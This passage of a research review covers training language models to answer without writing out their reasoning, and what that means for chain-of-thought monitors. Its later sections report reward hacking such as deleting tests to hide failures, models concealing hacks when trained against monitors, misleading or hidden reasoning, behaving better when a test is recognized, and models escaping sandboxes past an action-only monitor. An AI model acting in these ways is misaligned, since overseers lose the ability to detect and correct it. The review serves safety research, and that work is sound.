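For the training target, the model writes two separate chains of thought about each question. The researchers take the readout again at the end of each chain and average the two. Suppose a question has options A and B. Before reasoning, the model gives A a probability of 0.4. After one chain it gives A 0.9, and after the other 0.7, so the target is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The model then trains to produce those probabilities immediately after the question, with no chain in between. The main part of the loss is:

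loss = −Σ target probability × log(direct probability)

At the model's original direct probability of 0.4, the loss is about 0.84. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when that probability reaches 0.8, and rises again above 0.8. As with the shares of simulations in Hex, the model learns how close the options are as well as which one ranked first. A small additional penalty limits how far its direct answers drift from the original ones, so that it forgets less of what it already knew.

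Duan and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen model and tested them on 10,938 questions from fields such as law, medicine and finance.

| Model | Direct answer before training | Chain of thought | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 61.4% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| 27 billion parameters | 73.8% | 79.5% | 79.2% |

After training, both models answered directly about as accurately as the originals did with a chain of thought. The larger model took about a tenth of a second to answer a typical question.

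Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers obtained the answers. Before training, the models wrote their direct answers as text, and invalid responses counted as wrong. After training, the researchers used the readout, which always gives a valid option. The larger model did fairly well with the readout even before training. But on newly written questions not used in training, the trained readout was about seven points more accurate than the untrained one, so training also contributed.

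The share of written reasoning's benefit that training captured also varied widely between tasks. It captured most of the benefit when the model had to recognize what a user wanted, identify an emotion or judge whether a request was harmful. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests with many difficult academic questions, it captured a quarter or less. Duan and colleagues think this is because such questions require intermediate results that training on the final probabilities does not teach the model to compute. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the teacher's reasoning was not very good, and training made the direct answers less accurate.

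As in amortization, the method uses extra computation up front to save computation on later answers. The larger model trained on 39,279 questions and had to write about 78,600 chains of thought to produce its targets. If each later direct answer saves one chain of similar length, the savings equal the computation spent on writing after about 78,600 questions, not counting the computation used to adjust the weights.

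### A proof with secret bits

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradually removing reasoning steps works for one mathematical problem, using a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A proof is useful here because experiments cannot show whether the method works for some general reason or only happened to work in the cases tried.

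In the problem, each question is a list of numbers that are all 1 or −1. The answer is the product of a secret subset of them, and the model has to learn from examples which positions count. This is extremely hard to learn from questions and answers alone. If 32 of 64 positions count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and a guess with even one position wrong predicts the answer no better than chance, so training gives almost no indication that a guess is close. Earlier researchers had proved that the usual training methods fail with only questions and answers unless they have an impractical amount of data or computation.

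Written steps make the problem much easier by splitting it into products of two numbers, so the model can find the right pair for each product separately. With eight secret positions, the model can learn four products of pairs, then two products of those results, and finally the answer.

Huang and colleagues first train the model on all these steps. They then blank out the four pair products, and in the next stage the two products after that, which leaves only the answer. The finished model gives the answer in a single forward pass, with each layer of the network computing one level of the calculation. Eight secret positions therefore need three layers and three training stages, and 1,024 would need ten of each. Removing the steps one at a time, as Deng and colleagues did, would take seven stages for eight positions and 1,023 stages for 1,024 positions. Huang and colleagues proved that the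 amount of training data needed grows only moderately with the length of the list, as it does when the model keeps writing its steps.

The proof supports Deng and colleagues' finding that written steps can help during training even if the model later stops writing them. But Huang and colleagues made the problem easier in ways that ordinary training does not. They fixed the part of the network that multiplies two numbers, limited which positions each layer could use, and removed steps in groups that matched the structure of the calculation. In multiplication, many pairs can also be combined at the same time, so a few layers can replace many written steps. The proof does not show that a language model could do without written steps when each step depends on the one before.

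### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also stop writing its reasoning in words and still work through intermediate steps before it answers. Models represent information internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In ordinary reasoning, the model has to turn the result of each forward pass into a token before using it in the next. Some researchers instead train models to carry out the intermediate steps with the vectors themselves.

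Shen, Yan and colleagues (*CODI*, 2025) trained a single model to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors, and to have a similar internal state at a chosen token in both cases. At the scale of GPT-2, reasoning with vectors was as accurate on GSM8K as written reasoning and used a chain about a third as long. According to Shen and colleagues, no earlier method of reasoning without words had matched the accuracy of written reasoning on this benchmark at that scale.

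This differs from internalization as this report uses the term, because the model still does extra work before it answers. Its chain of thought is shorter and in a different form, so accuracy equal to that of written reasoning does not show that the model could answer in one step. However, it raises a similar problem to internalization for someone who wants to read the reasoning, because neither leaves steps in words.

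### Training stops, but practice continues

All the language models described above learned in a training run that ended. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment for at most 24 hours, and Duan and colleagues went through their questions once. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training. A model that has since answered the same question a million times is no faster or more accurate on it than it was the first time. It can use information in the current conversation, but nothing it works out there is stored in the weights.

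An animal has no separate training phase. Each time a rat presses a lever, the press can bring food and also change the connections that make the next press more likely. Even a test can change the rat, since pressing without food gradually weakens the response. Testing a model with fixed weights doesn't change it, so researchers can give it thousands of variations of a question without accidentally training it.

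Fixed weights also prevent a model from correcting itself through experience the way Adams's overtrained rats did when they pressed the lever less once it brought them food they disliked. If the right answer to a question changes after training, the model may keep giving the old one until someone corrects it in the prompt or retrains it.

Expert iteration is more like continuing practice, because the program's own games provide the positions it learns from next, but it too stops learning when its developers end the training. Yu and colleagues suggest running their method in a continuous loop, so that a model could use written reasoning only for problems it cannot yet solve directly. Engineers would still have to decide which answers to train on and when to update the weights. In a rat, by contrast, the connections between neurons change as it presses the lever, whether or not the resulting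 habit will be useful.

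## What does a model compute once the written steps are gone, and when does it fail?

A model trained to stop writing out its steps usually doesn't carry out the same steps internally. In the best-understood case, the model still does the small multiplications from its old written method but groups them differently. Other models mix calculation with remembered patterns. Such methods can work perfectly on problems like those in training and still fail when the problems change. Nobody appears to have run a true equivalent of the devaluation test on a model with internalized reasoning, though several experiments come close.

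### The hundreds digit of 4,321 × 6,789

Bai, Pres and colleagues (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025) analyzed a small network trained by stepwise internalization, which deletes written steps a few at a time. The network had two layers with four attention heads each. An attention head lets the network, at one position in the text, use information from earlier positions.

After training on 80,800 problems, the network multiplied four-digit numbers correctly in all 1,000 test problems. There are 81 million such pairs of numbers, so the network cannot have memorized the answers. A network of the same design trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and making it much larger did not help.

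To get one digit of a product, the network needs the total for that digit's column:

total for column k = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

Here a₀ is the ones digit of the first number, a₁ the tens digit, and so on, and likewise for b. The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For the hundreds digit of 4,321 × 6,789, the products are 3 × 9, 2 × 8 and 1 × 7, which add up to 50. The tens column comes to 2 × 9 + 1 × 8 = 26, so it carries 2. That makes the hundreds total 52, so the hundreds digit is 2.

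The network reads and writes numbers backward, with the ones digit first. In its first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time and stores the result at the current position. The results needed for the hundreds digit are stored at three positions.

| Position in the text | Digits the first layer combines there | Their products |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 of 6,789 | 3 and 9 | 27 |
| The 7 of 6,789 | 2 and 8; 1 and 7 | 16 and 7 |
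| The ones digit of the answer | 2 and 9; 1 and 8 | 18 and 8 |

When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer combine the results from these positions. The table leaves out 1 × 9, which affects the hundreds digit only through carries. Bai and colleagues suggest a couple of ways the network might obtain it but do not settle on one.

A head stores a blend of the vectors for 3 and 9, rather than the number 27 itself. This blend identifies the pair, so later parts of the network can use their product. Just before the output, the vectors for the ten digits form a prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other.

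Bai and colleagues checked whether each network relied on the right digits by swapping one digit of a question at a time and measuring how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the internalized network, every question digit that should affect an answer digit did. In the other network, early digits of the question had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer. The researchers could also estimate each column's total much more accurately from the internalized network's activity than from the other's.

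The network therefore does calculate, but it works column by column. The written steps in its training text multiplied the whole first number by each digit of the second in turn and kept a running sum. Producing the answer also helps the network somewhat, because each of the eight digits takes a separate forward pass, and the position of the first digit also stores information for later ones.

The network trained without steps was large enough to multiply but never learned how. It first learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the hundreds digit, and made no progress on the other four. It got about 81% of digits right but hardly any complete answers. When the researchers gave a two-layer network an extra training task, predicting each column's total, it reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. Written steps probably help in the same way, by directing training toward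 the intermediate results the answer depends on.

### How many steps fit in one pass?

A network can do many calculations at once within a layer, but a calculation that needs another's result must happen in a later layer. If each step depends on the one before and takes its own layer, a model with 40 layers can complete at most 40 steps before it has to write down a result.

A model that answers directly can fail even on two-step questions. To name the country where *Hamlet*'s author was born, it has to identify Shakespeare and then recall his birthplace. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Opening the Black Box* that many errors occur because the model identifies the intermediate answer, here Shakespeare, too late in its pass through the layers. Researchers could correct some of these errors by feeding the result from a later layer back into an earlier one. The training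 data needed for silent reasoning also grows exponentially with the number of steps, although starting with easier problems reduces the amount.

The limit matters less when a network can merge steps. Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 6 and then starts over. It stands at 3, and the model has to add 5, then 6, then 2. The written steps take the counter to 1, then 0, then 2. A network could do one addition per layer, or it could add all four numbers at once to get 16 and take the remainder after dividing by 7, which is also 2.

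In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on counters like this that ran for 15 to 25 steps, first with every intermediate state written out and then with fewer and fewer. Networks with four layers often learned to give the final state directly, and some with a single layer did too. Among networks with roughly the same number of weights, wide ones succeeded more often than deep ones, and those with one layer per step did poorly. This is good evidence that the networks do not simply carry out one written step in each layer.

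Merging can work even when the order of the steps matters. Two successive shuffles of three cards amount to one shuffle, so a network can merge neighboring pairs, then merge the results, and get through 16 shuffles in four rounds. However, the general method requires a network whose width grows with the square of the number of possible states. Three cards have only six arrangements, but a long calculation with large numbers can pass through millions of states, so a model would usually have to take its steps in order.

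Counters with 11 or 13 positions were also harder to internalize than those with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A network can split a 15-position counter into two smaller ones, with three and five positions, and run them side by side, but it cannot do this when the number of positions is prime.

Huang and colleagues replaced deleted steps with blank tokens, which gave their network extra positions for calculations that can run in parallel. The blanks don't add layers, so they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps within a single pass.

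Models that reason in vectors have more passes, but they don't necessarily use each pass for one step. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small model that used the CODI method and had six vectors to reason in. It had to multiply a number by each input in turn, add 1 each time, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 50. With two or three steps, the researchers could read the intermediate results from the model's internal activity. With four or more, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results.

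The model may have skipped the early results because it often did not need them. If the next input is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so it doesn't matter which came before. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, different starting points led to different results unless the input was zero, so the model had to keep track of everything. Its accuracy fell, and the readable intermediate results mostly disappeared.

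### Right answers by the wrong route

Merging steps gives the correct answer for every input if the network learns it properly. Many of the counter networks, however, were almost perfect on inputs drawn the same way as in training but failed when the inputs added up to unusually large or small totals. In the runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed step by step, accuracy on these unusual inputs fell as they removed more of the written states. It hardly fell in networks that kept writing every state.

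The researchers think the cause is the merging itself. A network that writes its steps only has to add two small numbers at a time and find the remainder. A network that adds 25 inputs at once has to find the remainder of a much larger total, and in training it rarely saw totals far from the average. These networks had not fully internalized the procedure by Tsilivis and colleagues' strict definition, which requires the fast model to agree with the slow one on every input.

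Other shortcuts are wrong. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) examined arithmetic problems that models answered without written steps. According to Pan and colleagues, the models often ignored the order of the numbers, treating 7 − 2 the same as 2 − 7. This worked as long as every problem followed the same template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the statements in each problem.

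Models can also skip a step by association. Many texts mention *Hamlet* and England together, so a model could answer the question about the playwright's birthplace without identifying Shakespeare. In one experiment Pan and colleagues describe, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers ruled out such direct links.

Direct answers can also rely on plausibility. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested several models on nested sentences, some describing unlikely events. At one of the higher complexity levels, reasoning first raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 percentage points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones. Without reasoning, Claude had apparently been guessing who did what to whom based on what was likely. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so this explanation does not fit every model.

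A single answer can combine recall and calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, as if looking up the sum in a table, while another part did the addition. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying digits from column to column. People's reports about how they do simple sums are unreliable in a similar way.

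More training sometimes replaces a shortcut with a general method. Pan and colleagues report that small networks often memorize their training examples first and, much later, switch suddenly to a method that also works on new examples. The switch comes sooner if more of the training examples require combining facts. Logan's participants went in the opposite direction, from counting through the alphabet to remembering the answers.

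### A devaluation test for a language model

A simple test would be to change the rule in the prompt, for instance by putting 12 × 34 in base eight, and check whether the model still gives the old answer. This changes which answer is correct rather than what a result is worth, so it is closer to Hardwick's experiment, in which people had to replace a practiced response.

An experimenter could instead change the goal. Suppose a model has learned to name the cheapest supplier without writing out the comparison, and the experimenter now writes in the prompt that the company cares only about fast delivery. If the model still names the cheapest supplier, its answer no longer depends on what the user wants.

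Even this is easier than what Adams's rats faced, because the model reads about the change just before it answers, while the rats got no reminder at the lever. A closer equivalent would use the three phases that *Predictive representations* (2024) describes in research on animals and people: learning, relearning and a test. First, the model would learn to name the cheapest supplier directly. Then it would train on separate documents reporting that this supplier had doubled its prices. Finally, it would get the original question with no reminder. The model should change its answer if it compares prices within the forward pass, but not if it has stored the supplier's name.

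The experimenter would also need to ask the model about the new prices, just as experimenters check that a rat refuses the food. Both the same model writing its steps and a version with less training should take the test. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the task was too hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by testing an agent's basic abilities before changing its surroundings or giving it several goals.

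No published experiment appears to have run either version of this test on a model with internalized reasoning. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is the closest in form. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each task came with two prompts that differed only in the outcome promised if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save in a given country. Judges who did not know the promised outcomes compared the two pieces of writing.

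The models did not reliably do better work for outcomes they claimed to prefer. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about experiments of this kind, reports that calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved its essays and grant abstracts, so the models were capable of better work. In an animal, working equally hard for a good and a bad outcome would suggest a habit. But these models had never practiced the tasks for the sake of those outcomes, and their stated preferences may not have reflected anything that drives their behavior.

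Another experiment used a card-sorting task in which the player has to work out from feedback whether to sort by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that a model made more errors by sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds. These errors aren't clear evidence of a habit, because any player has to make at least one to discover the change, and the model had learned the rule during the conversation, not through training.

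Altered versions of famous puzzles are an easier test to run. In the Monty Hall problem, a player chooses one of three closed doors, the host opens another with nothing behind it, and the player does better by switching to the third. If the doors are glass and the player has already chosen the one with the prize, switching is a mistake. A model that still recommends switching has answered the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one. However, few people know how a commercial model learned the original answer, so a failure would not show that internalized reasoning caused it.

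### Losing "wait" and "hmm"

Shortening a model's reasoning can do damage even before the written steps disappear. In a common form of self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, is given the correct solution, and another copy, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's answers without being given the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that this can train the student to sound certain without justification (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*).

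Researchers counted ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". On 100 hard mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model used these words about 182 times per answer, and its answers averaged 13,054 tokens. With the full solution in the prompt, it used them about nine times per answer, and its answers averaged 1,873 tokens. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution in the prompt. The training did not include AIME or MATH-500, which are sets of competition problems.

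| Answers used for training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct, so wrong answers cannot explain the damage. To test whether the missing expressions of doubt were responsible, the researchers used a different training method, which rewards correct answers and does not normally cause this problem, and penalized the model for using the ten words. Performance fell again, though by less. The penalty also made the answers shorter, so part of the drop may have come from the model having less text in which to work out the answer.

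The damage depended on how much the test problems differed from the training problems. In an earlier study, self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate when the training and test questions came from the same six types. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training on 128 problems or fewer quickly raised scores on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems the model trained on, the more its performance on unfamiliar ones declined.

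The problem got worse when the researchers kept updating the teacher to match the student, because the increasingly confident student produced an even more confident teacher. Yu and colleagues' proposal to run distillation in a continuous loop could have the same problem, though their teacher does not see the correct solution. Duan and colleagues' method may also be less vulnerable, because its teacher reasons without the solution and passes on any uncertainty between the options.

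### Fast decisions that add up badly

Duan and colleagues built single-pass models partly to reproduce Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options in one pass. TypeSafe AI has not published how it trained Jev, so Jev's failures are evidence about answering in a single pass, but not necessarily about internalization.

Duan and colleagues gave Jev 100 problems that stated how common each of four labels was and asked how likely each one was. Jev identified the most likely label every time, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true figure was 36%. Another 100 problems also required it to use a clue, and it chose the correct label on only 67 of them. Models that reasoned first got between 82 and 100 right.

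On ordinary benchmark questions, Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about five percentage points, a smaller gap than for any of the chatbots in the comparison. Those questions have one right answer, and Jev usually answers them correctly. It seems to be overconfident when the outcome itself is uncertain. This doesn't affect someone who wants only the best guess, but a program that acts whenever Jev gives a probability above 80% would act far too often.

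One of Duan and colleagues' own models, which did internalize its reasoning, had a similar weakness. An early version simulated about 330,000 voters in the 2024 US presidential election and correctly called 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC), one more than an older simulation in which a chatbot wrote each vote. But its vote-share errors were about twice as large. Because the two simulations used different underlying models, the single pass may not have caused the larger errors.

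Jev also did poorly on exact numbers. When the answer to a division fell close to the boundary between two whole numbers, Jev was within one of the correct whole number 97% of the time but exactly right only 44%. The accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, the model underlying Duan and colleagues' larger version, rose from 53% to 98% when it wrote out its reasoning.

The researchers tested single-pass decisions in longer tasks, using simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one condition, a language model did everything. In the other, Jev chose each action and the same language model filled in the details.

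| | Language model alone | With Jev choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time | 267 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | 696 seconds | 816 seconds |

Tasks took about 13 turns on average, so a small drop in accuracy per turn can have a large effect on how many tasks succeed. If each turn goes right 98% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, a model completes about 77% of tasks. At 97%, it completes about 67%. In practice, a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, but doing so takes extra turns, which helps explain why the slowest tasks became slower while typical ones became faster. Duan and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to this buildup of errors, but they also found empty responses caused by how they had connected the two models, and they could not isolate a dominant cause.

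### When the written reasoning comes back

A model that has stopped writing its reasoning can start again after a change to its weights. Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, trained models to answer questions about long documents by first listing the relevant evidence from each page. A marker in the prompt told the model to do this. Veselka then mixed the trained weights with the original ones:

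merged weights = original weights + α × (trained weights − original weights)

α ranges from 0, the original model, to 1, the fully trained one. With Mistral Small 3.1, the merged model at α = 0.25 wrote no visible reasoning and averaged 132 tokens per answer. At 0.5, it wrote out its reasoning for 77% of questions and averaged 1,637 tokens. The two scored 47.5 and 47.6 on the main document test, but the model at 0.5 did worse on most of the other tests.

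Veselka argues that the quieter model runs a compressed form of the evidence search as it answers. Removing the marker from its prompt lowered its score on the main test by 2.1 points, and a Qwen model treated the same way lost 3.4. On that test, the marker did not help models trained on the same answers without the evidence lists, so it is not simply a prompt that improves any model's score. But Veselka did not examine the models' internal computations, and the marker may activate something else they learned from the lists, such as which kinds of page to focus on.

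Further training can also bring reasoning back by accident. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, which can reason before it answers or skip the reasoning when the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would go. They set the model to skip the reasoning, then trained it to become less like a teacher that had been given a solution, which is the reverse of self-distillation.

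The size and direction of each adjustment depend on this quantity:

log(teacher's probability for a token) − log(student's probability for it)

Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 10%, while the teacher, which has seen a solution, gives it 2%. The natural log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is about −1.6. Ordinary self-distillation would make "wait" less likely, while the reversed version makes it more likely. After a while, the model began writing out its reasoning despite the empty space in the prompt. Its accuracy rose sharply but stayed below what the original model achieved with reasoning switched on. Its answers then grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed.

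This happened even when the teacher's solution was incorrect, so the model was probably not learning better mathematics. It could already reason in writing, and the training made it do so again. Nearly the same training made a related model with no separate reasoning mode write longer answers without improving them. When Baumann and colleagues instead trained the model toward a teacher with a correct solution and away from one with an incorrect solution, the two teachers' effects on its style largely canceled out, and its accuracy improved steadily.

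Neither experiment restored steps to a model that had lost the ability to write them. Tsilivis and colleagues found that training need not remove that ability. They trained a single network on a mix of examples with written chains of every length, each labeled with how long the answer should be. The network learned both to give the final state of a counter directly and to write out every step on request. But the steps it writes on request need not match what it does when it answers directly. Bai and colleagues' network, for example, reached its direct answers to multiplication problems by adding up columns. If it could still write out its work, it would presumably do so row by row, as in its training text.

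## What can a monitor still see when the reasoning is not written down?

When a model answers directly, a monitor can still read the question and answer, watch what the model does, and examine its internal activity. The monitor can no longer read the model's reasoning, which is often the best evidence of misbehavior. Researchers have several partial substitutes, but none can yet replace a readable chain of thought.

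### Why read a chain of thought?

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and an automatic test shows whether the program works. The model could delete the test instead of fixing the bug. A monitor that sees only the deletion may assume the test was outdated, unless it can also read the chain of thought, where the model may have written that it can't fix the bug and that deleting the test will hide the failure.

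Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the intended work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking in the chains of thought of another, o3-mini, during programming tasks. They found that reading the chains could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o was weaker than o3-mini, which is encouraging for people who have to oversee models more capable than themselves. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the same advantage for later models.

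A useful monitor must also avoid flagging honest work. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehavior it catches by the share of honest work it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehavior and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

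Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model may leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought on an easy task, but often has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard one. The text holds intermediate results that the model needs later, such as 360 and 48 in the written solution to 12 × 34. A complicated harmful plan would need written steps for the same reason, so the model may write down evidence against itself. Korbak (2025) also reports in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that models struggled to keep information out of their chains even when told to.

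In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that if developers reward only the result, not the chain of thought, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in that chain. When Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor of its chain of thought, it learned to conceal its reward hacking. Pachocki also cautions that a model may have harmful tendencies it can act on without a chain of thought, and that training gives it no reason to write those down.

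### When a hard task becomes an easy one

Schulz (2025) uses this argument to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. A developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it works without its chain of thought, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous ability the chain makes possible.

Training a model to reason without writing out the steps can deprive a monitor of early warning. Suppose a model needs twenty written steps to work out how to get around a company's security, and a monitor recognizes the plan by the third. If training enables the model to find the plan in a single forward pass, the monitor sees nothing until the model acts. Training on harmless planning problems might be enough to cause this, if the skill carries over to security.

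Developers can also cause this loss without trying to remove written steps. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its perplexity measures how poorly it predicts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a written chain of thought, and that some design changes also improve this ability. This process differs from Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion of steps, but it has the same consequence for a monitor.

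Pachocki gives better pretraining as one reason OpenAI can rely less and less on chains of thought. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And they increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

### Missing, misleading and shorter text

The model given the bug to fix could delete the test without writing anything first. The monitor would then see only the deletion, just as it sees only the output when any model answers directly.

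The model could also write that it is deleting a test because the test is outdated, when it is actually trying to hide a bug. This can be worse than giving no reason, because the monitor may believe the false one. Liu and colleagues distinguish several ways a chain of thought can fail to reflect the model's computation. A model may reach an answer first and invent reasons for it, write its reasoning in a code, or fill the chain with irrelevant text while it calculates internally. They call the last of these internalized reasoning, although the model still writes a chain.

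Training can produce misleading text if it rewards the wrong thing. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded a model for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead another model. The rewarded model learned, among other things, to express doubts and then ignore them.

The model could also write just "remove test" without the reason. When a model shortens its chain, it may cut only repetition, or it may also cut evidence the monitor needs. According to The Stack, OpenAI's safety documentation for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra describes shorter chains that often omit or weaken this evidence.

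Developers may be able to repair short reasoning chains, because there is still some text to improve. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its chain carries more information about its output. Earlier training had compressed one model's reasoning, and the extra training made its chains easier to monitor. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't directly train the model to fool one. But a chain can help predict an answer without describing how the model computed it.

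### Calculating behind irrelevant text

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on simple artificial tasks, such as multiplying four-digit numbers or working through five to seven nested arithmetic operations. The models had to answer without written reasoning. In some tests, the researchers put the same filler text before every answer.

The filler improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though some models did not benefit. Another model gained 30 points, but its provider did not let the researchers fully control the filler, so that result may be misleading. A monitor reading the filler would learn nothing about the calculation, because the text was the same for every question.

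The scores without filler matter just as much for monitoring. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking models by these scores, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. Even so, one model can easily solve a task that another fails when neither writes out its steps.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4.5 to withhold the product whenever it was odd. With filler, the model withheld 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%, and its multiplication was no less accurate. This is a modest achievement, because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model could follow the rule by checking the last digit of each number. Filler brought no significant improvement on harder rules.

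It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from extra calculation. In one multiplication test, filler still helped a Qwen model when the researchers blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question. So filler must sometimes help in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

Reinforcement learning gave the Qwen model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler but no lasting benefit from using it, and training the model on examples didn't produce one either. These results are consistent with Deng and colleagues' success with multiplication, because their model first learned useful written steps and then learned to do without them.

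### From May to December 2026

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. The report concludes that oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and it identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Taylor's (2026) summary describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitors, but says it is under significant pressure.

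In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* said that existing oversight methods largely work well on current systems. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in vectors will replace those that reason in text, and about whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. AISI also warned that some losses could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely measure many of the features that oversight relies on.

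By December, AISI had measurements as well as expert opinion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of these features are weakening in models AISI tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes. OpenAI's system card for Astra, its published safety report on the model, says that similar problems in the training data may have inflated an earlier estimate.

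Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Korbak and colleagues' argument still seems to hold for tasks a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, though there are now fewer of these. Astra did not appear able to hide its reasoning on those tasks, according to the system card.

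In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor checked only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, which still refused to try in 64% of all its test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so watching actions remains useful, especially when misbehavior takes many visible steps.

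### Looking inside and testing from outside

A probe is a small program that learns to detect something from a model's internal activity. For example, researchers can collect activity from honest and deceptive answers, train a probe to tell the two apart, and run it on activity from new answers. Unlike a monitor that reads the chain of thought, a probe does not need the model to write anything.

Baherwani and colleagues trained probes on the Qwen model's internal activity while it processed filler. With one kind of filler that helped the model, the probes predicted the correct answer better than they did without filler. Monitoring internal activity could therefore reveal calculations that don't appear in the text, although a probe can also find information that the model never uses.

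Researchers also have to probe for the right thing. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network worked by columns, so a probe for only the row totals in its training text could have missed much of what it was doing. According to Taylor's summary, companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced ways of examining a model's internal activity are not ready for most safety-critical uses. Pachocki proposes training monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity, which might combine the strengths of probes and chain monitoring.

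Behavioral tests, such as posing 12 × 34 in base eight, don't require written reasoning or access to the model's internals. They can show that a model ignores something important, even if nobody knows how it computes its answers. But they cover only the situations that testers think of. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. According to Taylor's summary, this already threatens the validity of some safety audits.

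### Does the answer depend on the chain?

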